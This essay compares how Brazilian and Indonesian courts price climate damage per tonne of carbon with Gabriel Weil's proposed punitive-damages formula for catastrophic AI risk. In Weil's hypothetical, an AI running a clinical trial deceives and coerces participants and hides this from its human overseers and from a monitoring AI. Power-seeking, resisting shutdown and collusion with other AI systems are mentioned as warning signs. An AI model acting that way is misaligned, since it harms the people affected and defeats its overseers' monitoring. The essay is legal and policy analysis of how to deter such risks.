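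In 2021 Brazil's National Council of Justice told judges to consider the effect on the climate when they award environmental damages, but it didn't tell them how to measure that effect. A working group of judges and researchers spent almost two years on a method. Its members wanted to use the social cost of carbon (SCC), according to Dialogue Earth's *Brazilian courts have begun accounting for climate damage*, but no official Brazilian body had set one. Rafaela Santos Martins da Rosa, a federal judge who became the group's deputy coordinator, said it was difficult to reach a consensus on the price.

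The group settled on a minimum of $5 a tonne, taken from the Amazon Fund's original agreement, which was then more than 15 years old. Under the protocol, judges can use a higher price and are expected to do so if the Brazilian government recognises one.

The Amazon Fund used the $5 price to raise money for protecting forests. The price does not measure harm, and it is below the lowest of the four US values published in 2021, which was $14. But using it as a minimum lets a judge make an award without choosing between rival economists, and a court pricing AI risk might want the same advantage. Prosecutors quickly used the protocol, filing 193 suits in November and December 2024 against more than 600 alleged deforesters and seeking R$1.3 billion (about $240 million) for environmental damage.

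### Awards and refusals

Some Brazilian judges had priced carbon before the protocol existed. In 2009 a fire burned about 54 hectares of sugar cane in São Paulo state during a ban on burning, and prosecutors sued the company Usina Mandu. An appeal panel rejected the claim for lack of objective proof, but a larger panel accepted a rough estimate. It assumed the fire emitted 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare and multiplied the total by the price of carbon on a Brazilian exchange. In 2020 the court fixed the sum at R$215,655.50 before interest. If the court still assumed 15 tonnes per hectare, the price was about R$266 a tonne.

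Starting in December 2018, IBAMA, Brazil's federal environment agency, brought nine suits against timber companies and asked for damages based on the SCC. A court in Macapá awarded R$1,447,650.20 against the company Souza Brilhante, using a price from the United Nations' economic commission for Latin America instead of the one IBAMA had proposed. Another judge ordered Floresta Verde to pay R$1 million without using a price per tonne, after weighing the gravity of the harm, the company's fault and its ability to pay. American juries consider similar factors when they set punitive damages, so the Floresta Verde award is closer in form than the others to what Weil proposes for AI, though the judge did not calculate expected harm.

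The federal court in Santarém ruled on two timber cases in October 2024. In one, it ordered the company Madevi to pay for local environmental damage but awarded nothing for climate damage, because it found no scientific consensus and no legal standard for the amount. In the other, it ordered Madeira Nova Aliança to pay R$327,201.32 for other damage and did not address the social cost of carbon. The court corrected that omission in December 2025, according to JUMA's *IBAMA vs. Madeira Nova Aliança (Timber deposit in Placas and climate damage)*. It ordered the company to pay at least $5 a tonne and left the exact sum to the enforcement stage.

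The Climate Litigation Database's entry for *Federal Environment Agency (IBAMA) v. Madeira Nova Aliança Ltda* records that IBAMA had asked for R$2,957,915.77 for 11,178.82 tonnes of emissions, or about R$265 a tonne. At the official minimum of $5 a tonne, damages would be about $56,000, roughly a tenth of the claim. The minimum seems to have helped IBAMA win some damages from a court that had recently found no standard to apply. But it may also limit how much IBAMA gets if judges treat it as the normal price.

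Judges in the Antimary cases have used a price per tonne to set damages. In April 2025 a court ordered Paolo de Lima Paulo to pay R$1,957,677.57 (about $352,000) for almost 79,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, at $5 a tonne. His case and da Silva's are among 22 that prosecutors brought over the Antimary settlement.

IBAMA sued a landowner's estate and family over 913.35 hectares of cleared forest in Ulianópolis, in Pará state. An environmental network, Observatório do Clima, joined the case to advise the court and calculated the climate damage at R$23,159,018.18, using $5 a tonne. The Climate Litigation Database reports that the court, in its August 2025 judgment, thought the calculation had notable value but refused to award the money. The judgment is at least a partial exception to what da Rosa told Dialogue Earth, that there was no record of a judge refusing to apply the protocol since its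 publication.

The court rejected the request for $5 a tonne because it had come from an adviser rather than a party, the two sides had not fully argued it, and no expert had given technical evidence. Without that evidence, the court would not apply a generic estimate such as a price per tonne. It also found that the forest was recovering and that the evidence did not link the heirs directly to the damage. Another court could therefore accept $5 a tonne in a better-prepared case without contradicting this one.

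The demand for expert evidence was reasonable even though the price was the official minimum, because the court still had to decide how many tonnes to multiply it by. At an exchange rate of about R$5.2 to the dollar, Observatório do Clima's sum works out to nearly 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare. The da Silva judgment used 592 tonnes per hectare, and the Amazon Fund assumes 367.

### The Kruger case

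The largest claim of this kind is IBAMA's suit against Dirceu Kruger, a cattle rancher, over 5,600 hectares of forest in Amazonas. Inspectors had repeatedly fined him for illegal clearing between 2003 and 2016. IBAMA asked for R$292,118,400, based on 901,600 tonnes at €60 a tonne, a price it attributed to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

On 12 July 2024 the court barred Kruger from disposing of assets worth up to R$292,118,400, so that money would be available if he lost. It had not decided that he owed that sum. The Guardian reported that month that he had been told to pay more than $50 million, in an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2024) reproduces. However, the same article also says that the court froze his assets, as does the headline of A Gazeta do Acre's *Pecuarista tem R$ 292 milhões em bens bloqueados após crime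 ambiental* (2024).

JUMA's *IBAMA vs. Dirceu Kruger (Illegal deforestation in the Amazon and climate damage)* lists the case as pending and records no final order to pay. JUMA last updated its database between 21 May and 1 June 2026. The court has already given Kruger 90 days to submit a plan for restoring the forest's capacity to absorb carbon, cut off his access to official credit, and banned him from trading cattle or buying chainsaws.

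The final sum depends heavily on the price the court chooses, and also on a conversion that IBAMA appears to have missed. According to the first order of the Manaus court (7ª Vara Federal Ambiental e Agrária da SJAM), IBAMA multiplied 5,600 hectares by 161 tonnes of carbon per hectare to get 901,600 tonnes. It then multiplied those tonnes of carbon by a price per tonne of carbon dioxide, without the conversion in the protocol's fourth step. IBAMA had used a converted figure, 367 tonnes per hectare, in its suit against Madeira Nova Aliança. The table shows the calculation with and without the conversion.

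| Price per tonne | 901,600 tonnes, as claimed | About 3.3 million tonnes, after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| $5, Brazil's minimum | $4.5 million | $16.5 million |
| €60, IBAMA's price | €54 million | €198 million |
| $190, EPA's central value for 2020 | $171 million | $628 million |

EPA's price is only a rough guide here because Kruger's emissions came earlier. For both the asset freeze and the restoration plan, the court used tonnes of carbon without converting them to carbon dioxide. With the conversion, IBAMA's claim at €60 per tonne would have exceeded R$1 billion. NHTSA had also confused carbon with carbon dioxide, but in Kruger's case the mistake favours the defendant.

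The court was more alert to the risk of charging Kruger twice. In its first order, it noted that he already faced six civil suits, as well as criminal cases, over the same clearing. It told IBAMA to specify its claims so that the awards would not overlap. Kruger could also be charged twice if he restored the forest and paid for all the carbon it had lost.

An early asset freeze is useful when the eventual award might be large. Tigre and Cirne warn that defendants in Brazilian environmental cases may dissolve companies, transfer assets or understate their value before anyone can collect.

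### Indonesia, and the limits of the method

Indonesian courts use much the same formula. They estimate the emissions from the burned or cleared land, multiply them by a social cost of carbon and order the company to pay the state. Tigre and Cirne list six judgments between 2017 and 2021, starting with one against the palm oil company Kalista Alam, and say that Indonesian awards inspired similar claims in Brazil. Dialogue Earth reports that the Indonesian cases cover damage to peatland as well as forest.

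In these countries, once a court finds that the clearing was illegal, it can charge for the emissions without deciding how much carbon a company may fairly emit. Lawful emissions are harder to charge for. In 2010 prosecutors in São Paulo sued airlines for the greenhouse gases from Guarulhos airport and asked for enough new forest to offset them. The trial judge and the state appeal court both rejected the claim, holding that the airport's environmental permit and the aviation authority's approval already dealt with the emissions.

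A pending suit over a coal power station in Paraná state seeks damages based on the SCC in a case that isn't about forestry, but it too alleges unlawful conduct, in this case running the plant without the necessary licences. An AI developer that had followed every applicable rule would be more like the airlines than Kruger.

Courts also agree less on price than the protocol might suggest. Tigre and Cirne report that Brazilian awards have ranged from $5 to $60 a tonne. They found 43 climate damages cases against corporate defendants up to November 2025. In nine of them, a court had recognised climate harm and put a value on it, while many of the rest were still at an early stage.

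### What American plaintiffs claim instead

No suit over global emissions has led to damages, in the United States or elsewhere. According to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) of the London School of Economics' 2026 litigation report, no "polluter pays" case has produced an order to pay. The report uses that term for suits over a company's contribution to global climate change, so this finding does not cover Brazil's deforestation awards.

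American cities and states usually argue that oil companies misled the public about climate change or created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. They ask the companies to cover the cost of coping with the effects. For example, *Supreme Court energy wins set up a blockbuster climate fight* (King and Clark, 2026) reports that Boulder wants Suncor and other companies to help pay for responding to drought, wildfires and other disasters. The plaintiff in such a case starts with a bill, for a drainage system or a fire service, and then has to show how much of it is due to climate change and how much of that share is due to the defendant.

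Tigre and Cirne think this causation problem, not valuation, is the main obstacle in the United States. They may be right about the cases so far, but hardly any have got far enough for a court to examine a damages estimate. If a plaintiff tried to use the social cost of carbon, the wide range of estimates could be as hard to overcome as causation.

State "climate superfund" laws are meant to avoid both problems by spreading a total cost among fossil fuel producers. They are named after the federal programme that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic waste. Under Vermont's 2024 act, the state estimates what greenhouse gas emissions over a set period have cost it, then charges each large producer in proportion to its share of those emissions. New York's act instead divides a fixed total of $75 billion.

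Neither act needs a price per tonne, because each recovers one state's costs from a small group of companies. This approach fits the state's own losses better than the SCC would, but someone still has to estimate the total and trace the emissions. Business groups that sued over Vermont's act argue that the effect of one company's emissions is "impossible to measure accurately and fairly". The federal government has been suing since 2025 to block state climate laws and lawsuits, according to Baker Botts' *Climate Change Liability Trends for 2026*.

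The Supreme Court may stop many of the lawsuits before they reach the question of damages. At the October argument in Boulder's case, the Trump administration urged the justices to end the suit (Thakore and Kim, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*, 2026). Drugmand thought some justices seemed sceptical of the oil companies' broad constitutional arguments. ABC News reported that the Court appeared divided and in search of a consensus (*Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers*, 2026). If Boulder wins, it will still have to prove its losses at trial.

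### Past damage and the social cost of carbon

Most climate plaintiffs are suing over tonnes that companies emitted years ago, which have already done some of their damage and will do more. Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Climate Change Loss and Damage*, therefore divide the total harm into three parts:

- damage that past emissions have already done;
- damage that past emissions will still do;
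- damage that present and future emissions will do, which is what the SCC measures.

They use the same kind of model for all three. It compares people's incomes at the temperatures that occurred, or that models project, with their incomes if the emissions had never happened. The treatment of time differs, because past losses gain value until the date of payment while future losses are discounted. One formula covers both:

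value at settlement = D × (1 + r)^(s − t)

Here D is the damage in year t, s is the year of settlement and r is the discount rate. If the settlement is in 2020 and the rate is 2 per cent, $10 of damage in 2000 is worth about $14.86, and $10 of damage in 2040 is worth $6.73. At 5 per cent, the values are $26.53 and $3.77. A company that argues for a high discount rate to reduce what it owes for future harm would therefore owe more for past harm.

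Burke and colleagues compare this to interest on an unpaid debt. The victims could have used the money in the meantime, and without interest the emitter would profit from delaying payment. They use "debt" in the accounting sense and do not decide who has a legal duty to pay. A court or legislature would also have to choose the year responsibility begins. They note that in many legal settings it begins when the polluter first knew its conduct could hurt others.

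Their framework can estimate the damage one emitter has done to one country, so it fits a lawsuit better than a global social cost of carbon does. They calculate that US emissions since 1990 had caused about $2 trillion in damage worldwide by 2020, including $293 billion in India and $167 billion in Brazil. The emissions they trace to several large oil companies between 1988 and 2015 had caused between $50 billion and $200 billion in damage worldwide by 2020. These estimates cover only the effect of average temperature on income, so a city could not use them to claim damages for a flooded road.

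The Brazilian courts have not distinguished between past and future damage. A charge of $5 for each tonne lost in 2018 covers both, but the price was not an estimate of either. To make Kruger pay for the actual harm, the Manaus court would need a separate calculation for each year in which he cleared forest.

The size of an award could depend heavily on whether it covers future damage as well as past damage. At a 2 per cent discount rate, Burke and colleagues estimate that a tonne emitted in 1990 caused $4 of damage by 2020 and will cause another $327 by 2100. A plaintiff who could recover only for losses up to 2020 would get about 1 per cent of the total. Under the later Stanford estimates, the plaintiff would get about a tenth of the total, and the award for past damage would be 45 times larger.

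## Calculating a comparable figure for AI catastrophic risk

A Brazilian judge who awards damages at $5 a tonne needs only that price and the number of tonnes. A court that adopted Gabriel Weil's scheme for AI would have no equivalent of either, so the jury would have to estimate the expected cost of catastrophes that one company risked by training or releasing one system, but that never happened. The jury would then have to divide that sum among the people the system had hurt.

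In Weil's main example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It struggles to recruit participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker but more trusted AI system assigned to monitor it. The drug makes 100 participants ill. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with average losses of $1 trillion. The expected harm is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, so each of the 100 plaintiffs would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

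Weil treats the trial as a near miss because the system did something nobody wanted and concealed it. A system with more ambitious goals and a better understanding of its situation might have behaved well until it had the chance to do far more damage. Before release, the developer could not have been confident that any failure would be small.

### Weil's formula

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages:

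S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

| Term | Meaning | Value in the trial example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Punitive damages for one plaintiff | $20 million |
| N | Expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct | $2 billion |
| CP | The plaintiff's own compensatory damages | $100,000 |
| CT | Total expected harm from the defendant's conduct that is small enough to compensate | $10 million |
| EP | Elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury | 1 (assumed) |
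| EA | Average elasticity across all the compensable harms | 1 (assumed) |

Elasticity (EP) measures how far precautions against a small harm also reduce the uninsurable risk of a catastrophe. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2.

Suppose the same system also caused $10 million of losses through billing errors, and that fixing those errors would not help prevent a catastrophe. CT is now $20 million. EP is 1 for the trial participants and 0 for the overcharged customers, so EA is 0.5. A participant's share is still $20 million ($2 billion × (1/200) × 2), and the customers get no punitive damages.

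But only the ratio of the elasticities matters. If billing errors were the only harm, and preventing them would reduce the risk of catastrophe very slightly, EP and EA would be equal and the customers would collect the whole $2 billion. Weil wants punitive damages only where the small harm and the large risk are related, but a court would need a separate rule for deciding how closely related they must be.

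A larger difficulty is that Weil defines CT as expected harm, but then suggests that a court could simply measure the harm the system has done, since the company will presumably withdraw it once it has failed. The two amounts can be very different, and the choice between them affects whether companies expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause, which is Weil's aim. Suppose that before release there was a 1 per cent chance of a failure like the trial. If CT is the $10 million of harm actually done, the company has a 1 per cent chance of paying $2 billion, so it expects to pay $20 million for a risk worth $2 billion. If CT is the expected harm, which is 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000, each plaintiff receives $2 billion and the company owes $200 billion. That makes its expected payment correct, but the bill is 20 times the maximum liability insurance available, which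 is roughly $10 billion.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil approaches the same problem through the frequency of small failures, which he calls warning shots. Punitive damages could cover harms up to the largest insurable loss multiplied by the number of warning shots expected for each uninsurable catastrophe. If the largest insurable loss is $10 billion, the limit is $10 trillion with 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe and $100 billion with ten. In the trial example, a 1 per cent chance of a warning shot and a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe mean five warning shots per catastrophe, so the limit is $50 billion, far short of the $1 trillion at risk.

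Nobody knows the real ratio. Weil sees no strong reason to expect warning shots to be rare, but says companies would take too much risk if they were. A company could also escape punitive damages by preventing every small failure while leaving the risk of a catastrophe unchanged.

N also depends on where a court draws the line between insurable and uninsurable harm. Weil told Filan that his paper drew it at $1 trillion, far above what insurers cover now. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for a company that proved it could buy more insurance. A possible $50 billion disaster would count towards N if the threshold were $10 billion, but not if the company had bought $100 billion of cover.

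The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a simpler formula, based on a checklist of ways in which AI could kill everyone. Punitive damages would rise by a fixed rule for each item that applied to the case, which he hoped would limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil objects that many of the items are not simply true or false, and that giving them equal weight is arbitrary. Brazil's $5 minimum is also arbitrary, and it has helped prosecutors win awards. But a judge multiplies the $5 by an estimate of the carbon released, while a checklist score doesn't measure anything in particular.

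### What would take the place of a tonne

The SCC puts a price on a tonne of carbon dioxide, which does the same damage whether a careful or a careless company emits it. A government can therefore measure each company's emissions and charge them all the same price per tonne. AI has no equivalent unit. Weil pointed out to Filan that two systems of the same size can carry very different risks if one developer has done more safety research and taken more precautions. A tax on size would charge both developers equally and give neither a reason to make its system safer.

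In this sense, a tonne's contribution to climate risk is what Weil calls "relatively transparent", and an AI developer's contribution to catastrophic risk is far less so. The price of a tonne is not very transparent, since published estimates vary widely, but an error in the SCC changes every emitter's charge by the same proportion. If the true cost is $190 and a court charges $51, a company that emits twice as much as its rival still pays twice as much. An error in N affects only one defendant, so a court could charge a careful developer more than a reckless one.

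The SCC also has a clear baseline: the same world with one tonne less carbon dioxide emitted. For an AI system, the baseline depends on what other companies would have done. If a rival was about to release an equally dangerous system a month later, the first company may have added little to the total risk, or it may have added a great deal by forcing the rival to hurry. Weil accepts that tort law can't reach some of these effects. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI responds to the competition by releasing a system too early. If OpenAI's system then causes harm, Weil thinks no court would plausibly hold Meta liable. N therefore leaves out risks that a company creates by speeding up its competitors.

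Several companies often handle the same system. Filan asked about a case where one company trains a model, a second adapts it to a particular task and a third sells it. Weil answered that the injured person might be able to sue all three. The jury would then have to decide how much of the uninsurable risk came from each company's decision.

### Tracing a catastrophe step by step

An integrated assessment model links emissions to warming and warming to losses. Weil suggests a comparable chain for AI, built from evaluations, which are tests of what a system can do and how it tends to behave. Evaluators would list specific ways in which the system could cause an uninsurable catastrophe. For each one they would estimate the probability that the system is capable of it, and then the probability that a capable system would do it. As a formula:

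N ≥ Σ P(capable) × P(does it, if capable) × size of the harm

Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of being able to help someone build a weapon that kills a million people, and a 0.1 per cent chance of giving that help if it can. At $10 million a life, the harm is $10 trillion and the expected harm is $1 billion. If the chance of giving help is 1 per cent instead, the expected harm is $10 billion.

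It is easier to test whether a system can carry out dangerous steps than whether it would do so given a real opportunity. An evaluator can ask the system to attempt those steps under controlled conditions and see whether it succeeds. But Weil worries most about a patient, deceptive system, which would behave well during the test. Climate economists can at least extrapolate from past deaths and harvests, whereas nobody has observed an AI catastrophe.

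Weil calls the sum a lower bound because it omits any scenario that the evaluators didn't think of. It is a lower bound only if they haven't overestimated the scenarios they included. He also lists warning signs that aren't tied to any one scenario, such as seeking power, resisting shutdown and colluding with other AI systems, but gives no method for turning them into a probability. Judge Schlatter faced the same difficulty in Minnesota with the risks missing from the federal carbon price.

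### A figure made entirely of tail risk

The SCC mostly measures moderate harm, with some allowance for severe outcomes. In PAGE, the climate model that treats catastrophe most explicitly, the worst 5 per cent of runs accounted for at least 23 per cent of the average estimate. N, by contrast, comes entirely from harms too large for a company to pay for, because Weil leaves the rest to ordinary compensation.

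In the trial example, there is a 99.8 per cent chance of no uninsurable harm, so the median, 95th percentile and 99th percentile are all zero. A court therefore could not publish a central value and a high value as the working group did. It would have to use the average, which depends on one small probability and one very large loss.

The worst outcome can easily outweigh all the others. In his conversation with Filan, Weil supplemented his one-in-10,000 risk of a million deaths with a one-in-a-million risk that the same system would wipe out humanity. At $10 million a life, the first risk has an expected loss of $1 billion. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, a loss of $82 quadrillion, so the second risk has an expected loss of $82 billion. It is 100 times less likely than the first but makes up almost 99 per cent of N. As in Weitzman's dismal theorem, the answer depends mainly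 on the value the economist gives to the worst case.

Awards under Weil's formula also can't recover a sum that large. At $10 billion per award, covering the loss from one extinction would take more than eight million warning shots.

### The price of a life and the price of everyone's

Nobody could pay $82 quadrillion, which is several hundred times the world's yearly output. The $82 billion is easier to defend because it comes to $10 per person. Regulators derive the value of a statistical life from choices of roughly this kind. If people will each pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, a million people will together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The method does not work for large risks, because at a 5 per cent chance of extinction each person's share would be $500,000, which most people do not have.

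The method also treats extinction as 8.2 billion separate deaths, leaving out what people lose when there are no survivors. The $10 million figure reflects what Americans will pay, and people in poorer countries would pay less because they have less. Weil explained to Filan that tort awards for a death are lower than the regulators' figure, largely because they do not count the value of the victim's life to the victim. In an earlier paper, Weil considers changing that rule for AI cases.

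Counting only Americans, rather than the whole world, lowers the figure even more for AI than for carbon. The one-in-a-million risk is valued at $82 billion if a court counts all 8.2 billion people, but at $3.4 billion, or about 4 per cent of that, if it counts only the roughly 340 million Americans. The working group put the American share of climate damage at 7 to 23 per cent.

The choice of whose deaths to count could reverse a company's decision. Weil asked Filan to imagine a company with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion. Its expected profit is $50 billion. If the expected harm includes everyone alive, it exceeds the profit by $32 billion, but if it includes only Americans, the profit is nearly 15 times the harm. These figures exclude any benefits to customers. EPA could argue for a global carbon figure partly because climate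 damage abroad eventually costs Americans money. That argument does not apply to extinction, because the domestic figure already includes the American deaths, so the case for counting everyone has to be mainly moral.

Discounting matters much less than it does for carbon, at least if the catastrophe would come soon and a court counts only people alive today. The table shows the price of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction ten years from now. The last row adds everyone who would otherwise have been born in the following 1,000 years, assuming the population stays the same and people live to 80.

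| Who counts | No discounting | 2% a year | 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans alive today | $3.4 billion | $2.8 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Everyone alive today | $82 billion | $67 billion | $42 billion |
| Everyone alive today and those born over the next 1,000 years | $1,107 billion | $109 billion | $49 billion |

Raising the discount rate from 2 to 7 per cent cuts the figure for people alive today by less than 40 per cent, but it cuts the present value of a climate loss a century away by more than 99 per cent. Counting future generations therefore revives the dispute over the discount rate. Valuing people's lives equally whenever they are born would put the risk at over $1 trillion, about ten times the value at 2 per cent, and extending the horizon beyond 1,000 years would raise it further. A jury has no more evidence about how to weigh future lives than the working group had.

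Weil would also fix N at what a reasonable person would have estimated when the company trained or released the system, using the information that the company had or should have had. N would stay the same even if experts became more worried a year later. By contrast, the official price of a tonne emitted in 2020 rose as economists revised their methods and discount rates. Fixing N protects a company from paying damages based on knowledge that nobody had at the time, but the court must reconstruct an old estimate instead of using the best current one.

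### Estimates of the probability

Most of the available numbers come from asking people for estimates. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals. One question was about the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

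Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, three of the researchers behind the survey, report that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Even a flawless survey would measure only what researchers believe, and the quality of this one is disputed. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised it at the time, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods.

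The average answer depends heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University asked their audience an adapted version of the question, the mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording differed slightly, and more than two years of rapid progress had passed in the meantime. A plaintiff and a defendant could each find a group whose average supported their case.

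Individual experts disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 per cent, from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, gives 10 to 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives 10 to 25 per cent. The highest figure is about 10,000 times the lowest, whereas the middle 90 per cent of published SCC estimates differ by a factor of about 100. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the list is made up of famous people with strong views and is not a representative sample. Some of the estimates also cover only extinction, while others include a permanent loss of human control. The definition affects the price as well as the probability, because regulators can use the value of a statistical life to price deaths but have no comparable figure for the loss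 of control over humanity's future.

Several recent warnings are towards the high end. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whose earlier estimate was 46 per cent, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). A regulator could act on Christiano's warning, but a jury could not use it to calculate damages because it gives no probability.

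*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) also asked the survey's question of 241 AI models from 33 developers, requesting a probability, a 90 per cent interval, a short explanation and the most likely cause. The 10 per cent in the title falls between the human median and mean. That may be because the models learned from text in which people discuss these numbers. If so, their agreement adds little new evidence.

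These numbers describe the risk from all AI development, often with no time limit, so none of them is N. A court needs the risk from one decision by one company, a distinction Weil made when Filan raised the subject. Dividing the total among AI systems doesn't solve the problem. If the total risk of extinction were 5 per cent and 1,000 systems shared it equally, each would carry a one-in-20,000 risk worth $4.1 trillion, more than any company could pay. An equal division would also charge the safest system as much as the most dangerous, and Weil criticises a tax on size for the same fault.

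To turn experts' answers about climate disaster into a price, Pindyck also had to ask how far emissions would have to fall to prevent it. The AI surveys don't include an equivalent question, and it is hard to see how anyone could ask one without a unit of AI risk.

### How well forecasters have done

A jury might give more weight to experts with a good forecasting record. No one can have a record of predicting extinction, but many people have published forecasts of AI progress that can now be checked. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked 18 months of these forecasts and found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months"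 as six to 18 months.

The misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent in September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, was about 2054. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Todd now writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

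*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had reported forecasts on the same subject from a standing panel of experts, which Todd had joined. The median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Across all the questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so choosing the right expert would have removed only part of the doubt.

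Other forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that respondents to a survey about AI progress in 2025 gave a median prediction of 40 per cent for FrontierMath at the end of that year, and the result was 40.7 per cent. They underestimated the result on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress that Lifland and Kokotajlo helped to write, overestimated the pace. Their *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to 75 per cent.

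This record of experts underestimating AI does not show that their estimates of danger are also too low, though a plaintiff could argue that it does. Faster progress is a reason to worry more because it leaves less time to make systems safe, but a high score in mathematics is not in itself a step towards catastrophe. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. They predicted its effects on the world more accurately than its abilities, and N depends on both.

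AI systems may soon make better forecasts than people do. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems now match superforecasters on a standard set of questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) notes that it is still unclear how well they handle conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. N is the answer to a conditional question, because it is the amount by which releasing a particular system changed the chance of a catastrophe. The forecasters' successes also come from questions whose answers can eventually be checked, whereas nobody will learn whether a one-in-a-million estimate was right.

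### What a jury would know

In response to doubts about whether anyone can estimate N, Weil argues that the way a particular system failed will show the jury setting damages how dangerous it was to release. A regulator who writes rules in advance doesn't have that evidence.

Weil's definition of N limits this advantage. Suppose that before releasing the clinical trial system, its developer could reasonably have believed that it had a 1 per cent chance of being seriously misaligned, meaning that it would pursue aims its makers did not intend. Suppose also that a seriously misaligned system would have a 20 per cent chance of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe. Together these give the 0.2 per cent risk and the expected harm of $2 billion. After the trial, everyone knows that the system was misaligned, so with hindsight the risk was 20 per cent and the expected harm was $200 billion.

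Weil would have the jury use the first figure, because the developer did not have the later knowledge when it made its decision. He told Filan that the failure can still be evidence of what the developer knew or should have known. For example, if routine testing would have exposed the deception, the jury might decide that a reasonable developer would have estimated a 10 per cent chance of misalignment, which makes N $20 billion. This is a sensible use of the evidence, but jurors who had just heard how the system lied to sick people would find it hard to judge what the developer should have believed beforehand, and a mistake could multiply the award by 100.

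The formula also gives a total of $200 billion when CT is expected harm and the chance of a warning shot was 1 per cent. In that calculation, the company pays more because small failures are rare, not because the jury has used hindsight. A jury that used hindsight and also adjusted for the rarity of small failures would count the same fact twice and award $20 trillion.

Weil's other reply is that regulation depends on such an estimate too, but a rule often needs only a rough minimum. If a safety test costs $10 million and would halve the uninsurable risk, it is worth requiring whenever N is more than $20 million. The regulator does not have to decide whether N is $2 billion or $200 billion, though that difference could determine whether a defendant stays in business.

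The reply works better against detailed regulation. As Weil told Filan, regulators need to know what to do about a risk as well as how large it is, and AI companies are better placed to work out what to do. He also thinks juries' estimates can be rough, provided they are not biased in one direction, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average.

Bankruptcy weakens that argument. Suppose the right award is $20 billion, and a jury is equally likely to choose $1 billion or $39 billion. The average is correct, but a company that can pay no more than $10 billion expects to pay only $5.5 billion. The wider the juries' errors, the less the company expects to pay, because its limited assets reduce what it pays on high awards but not on low ones.

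Weil relies on compulsory insurance so that someone more cautious assesses the risk, particularly when a developer's leaders dismiss it. An insurer would have a strong reason to estimate the risk before a system's release, while the developer could still change the system. But the insurer would also have to predict what a jury might award, with no past catastrophes and few past verdicts to learn from.

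## Who could set an AI figure and how courts could use it

Weil would have the jury in each case estimate N, the expected uninsurable harm from a company's conduct. A legislature could instead tell an agency to publish an estimate that courts presume correct, or set a minimum award that plaintiffs may try to exceed. Courts could also continue to use no figure.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the amount | On what evidence | Who reviews it |
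|---|---|---|---|
| Rival experts | A jury, case by case | Testimony that the judge allows | The trial judge, then appeal courts |
| Official estimate, presumed correct | An agency, unless a party disproves its figure | The agency's record, plus anything the parties add | Courts ask whether the agency reasoned adequately, and appeal courts review the award |
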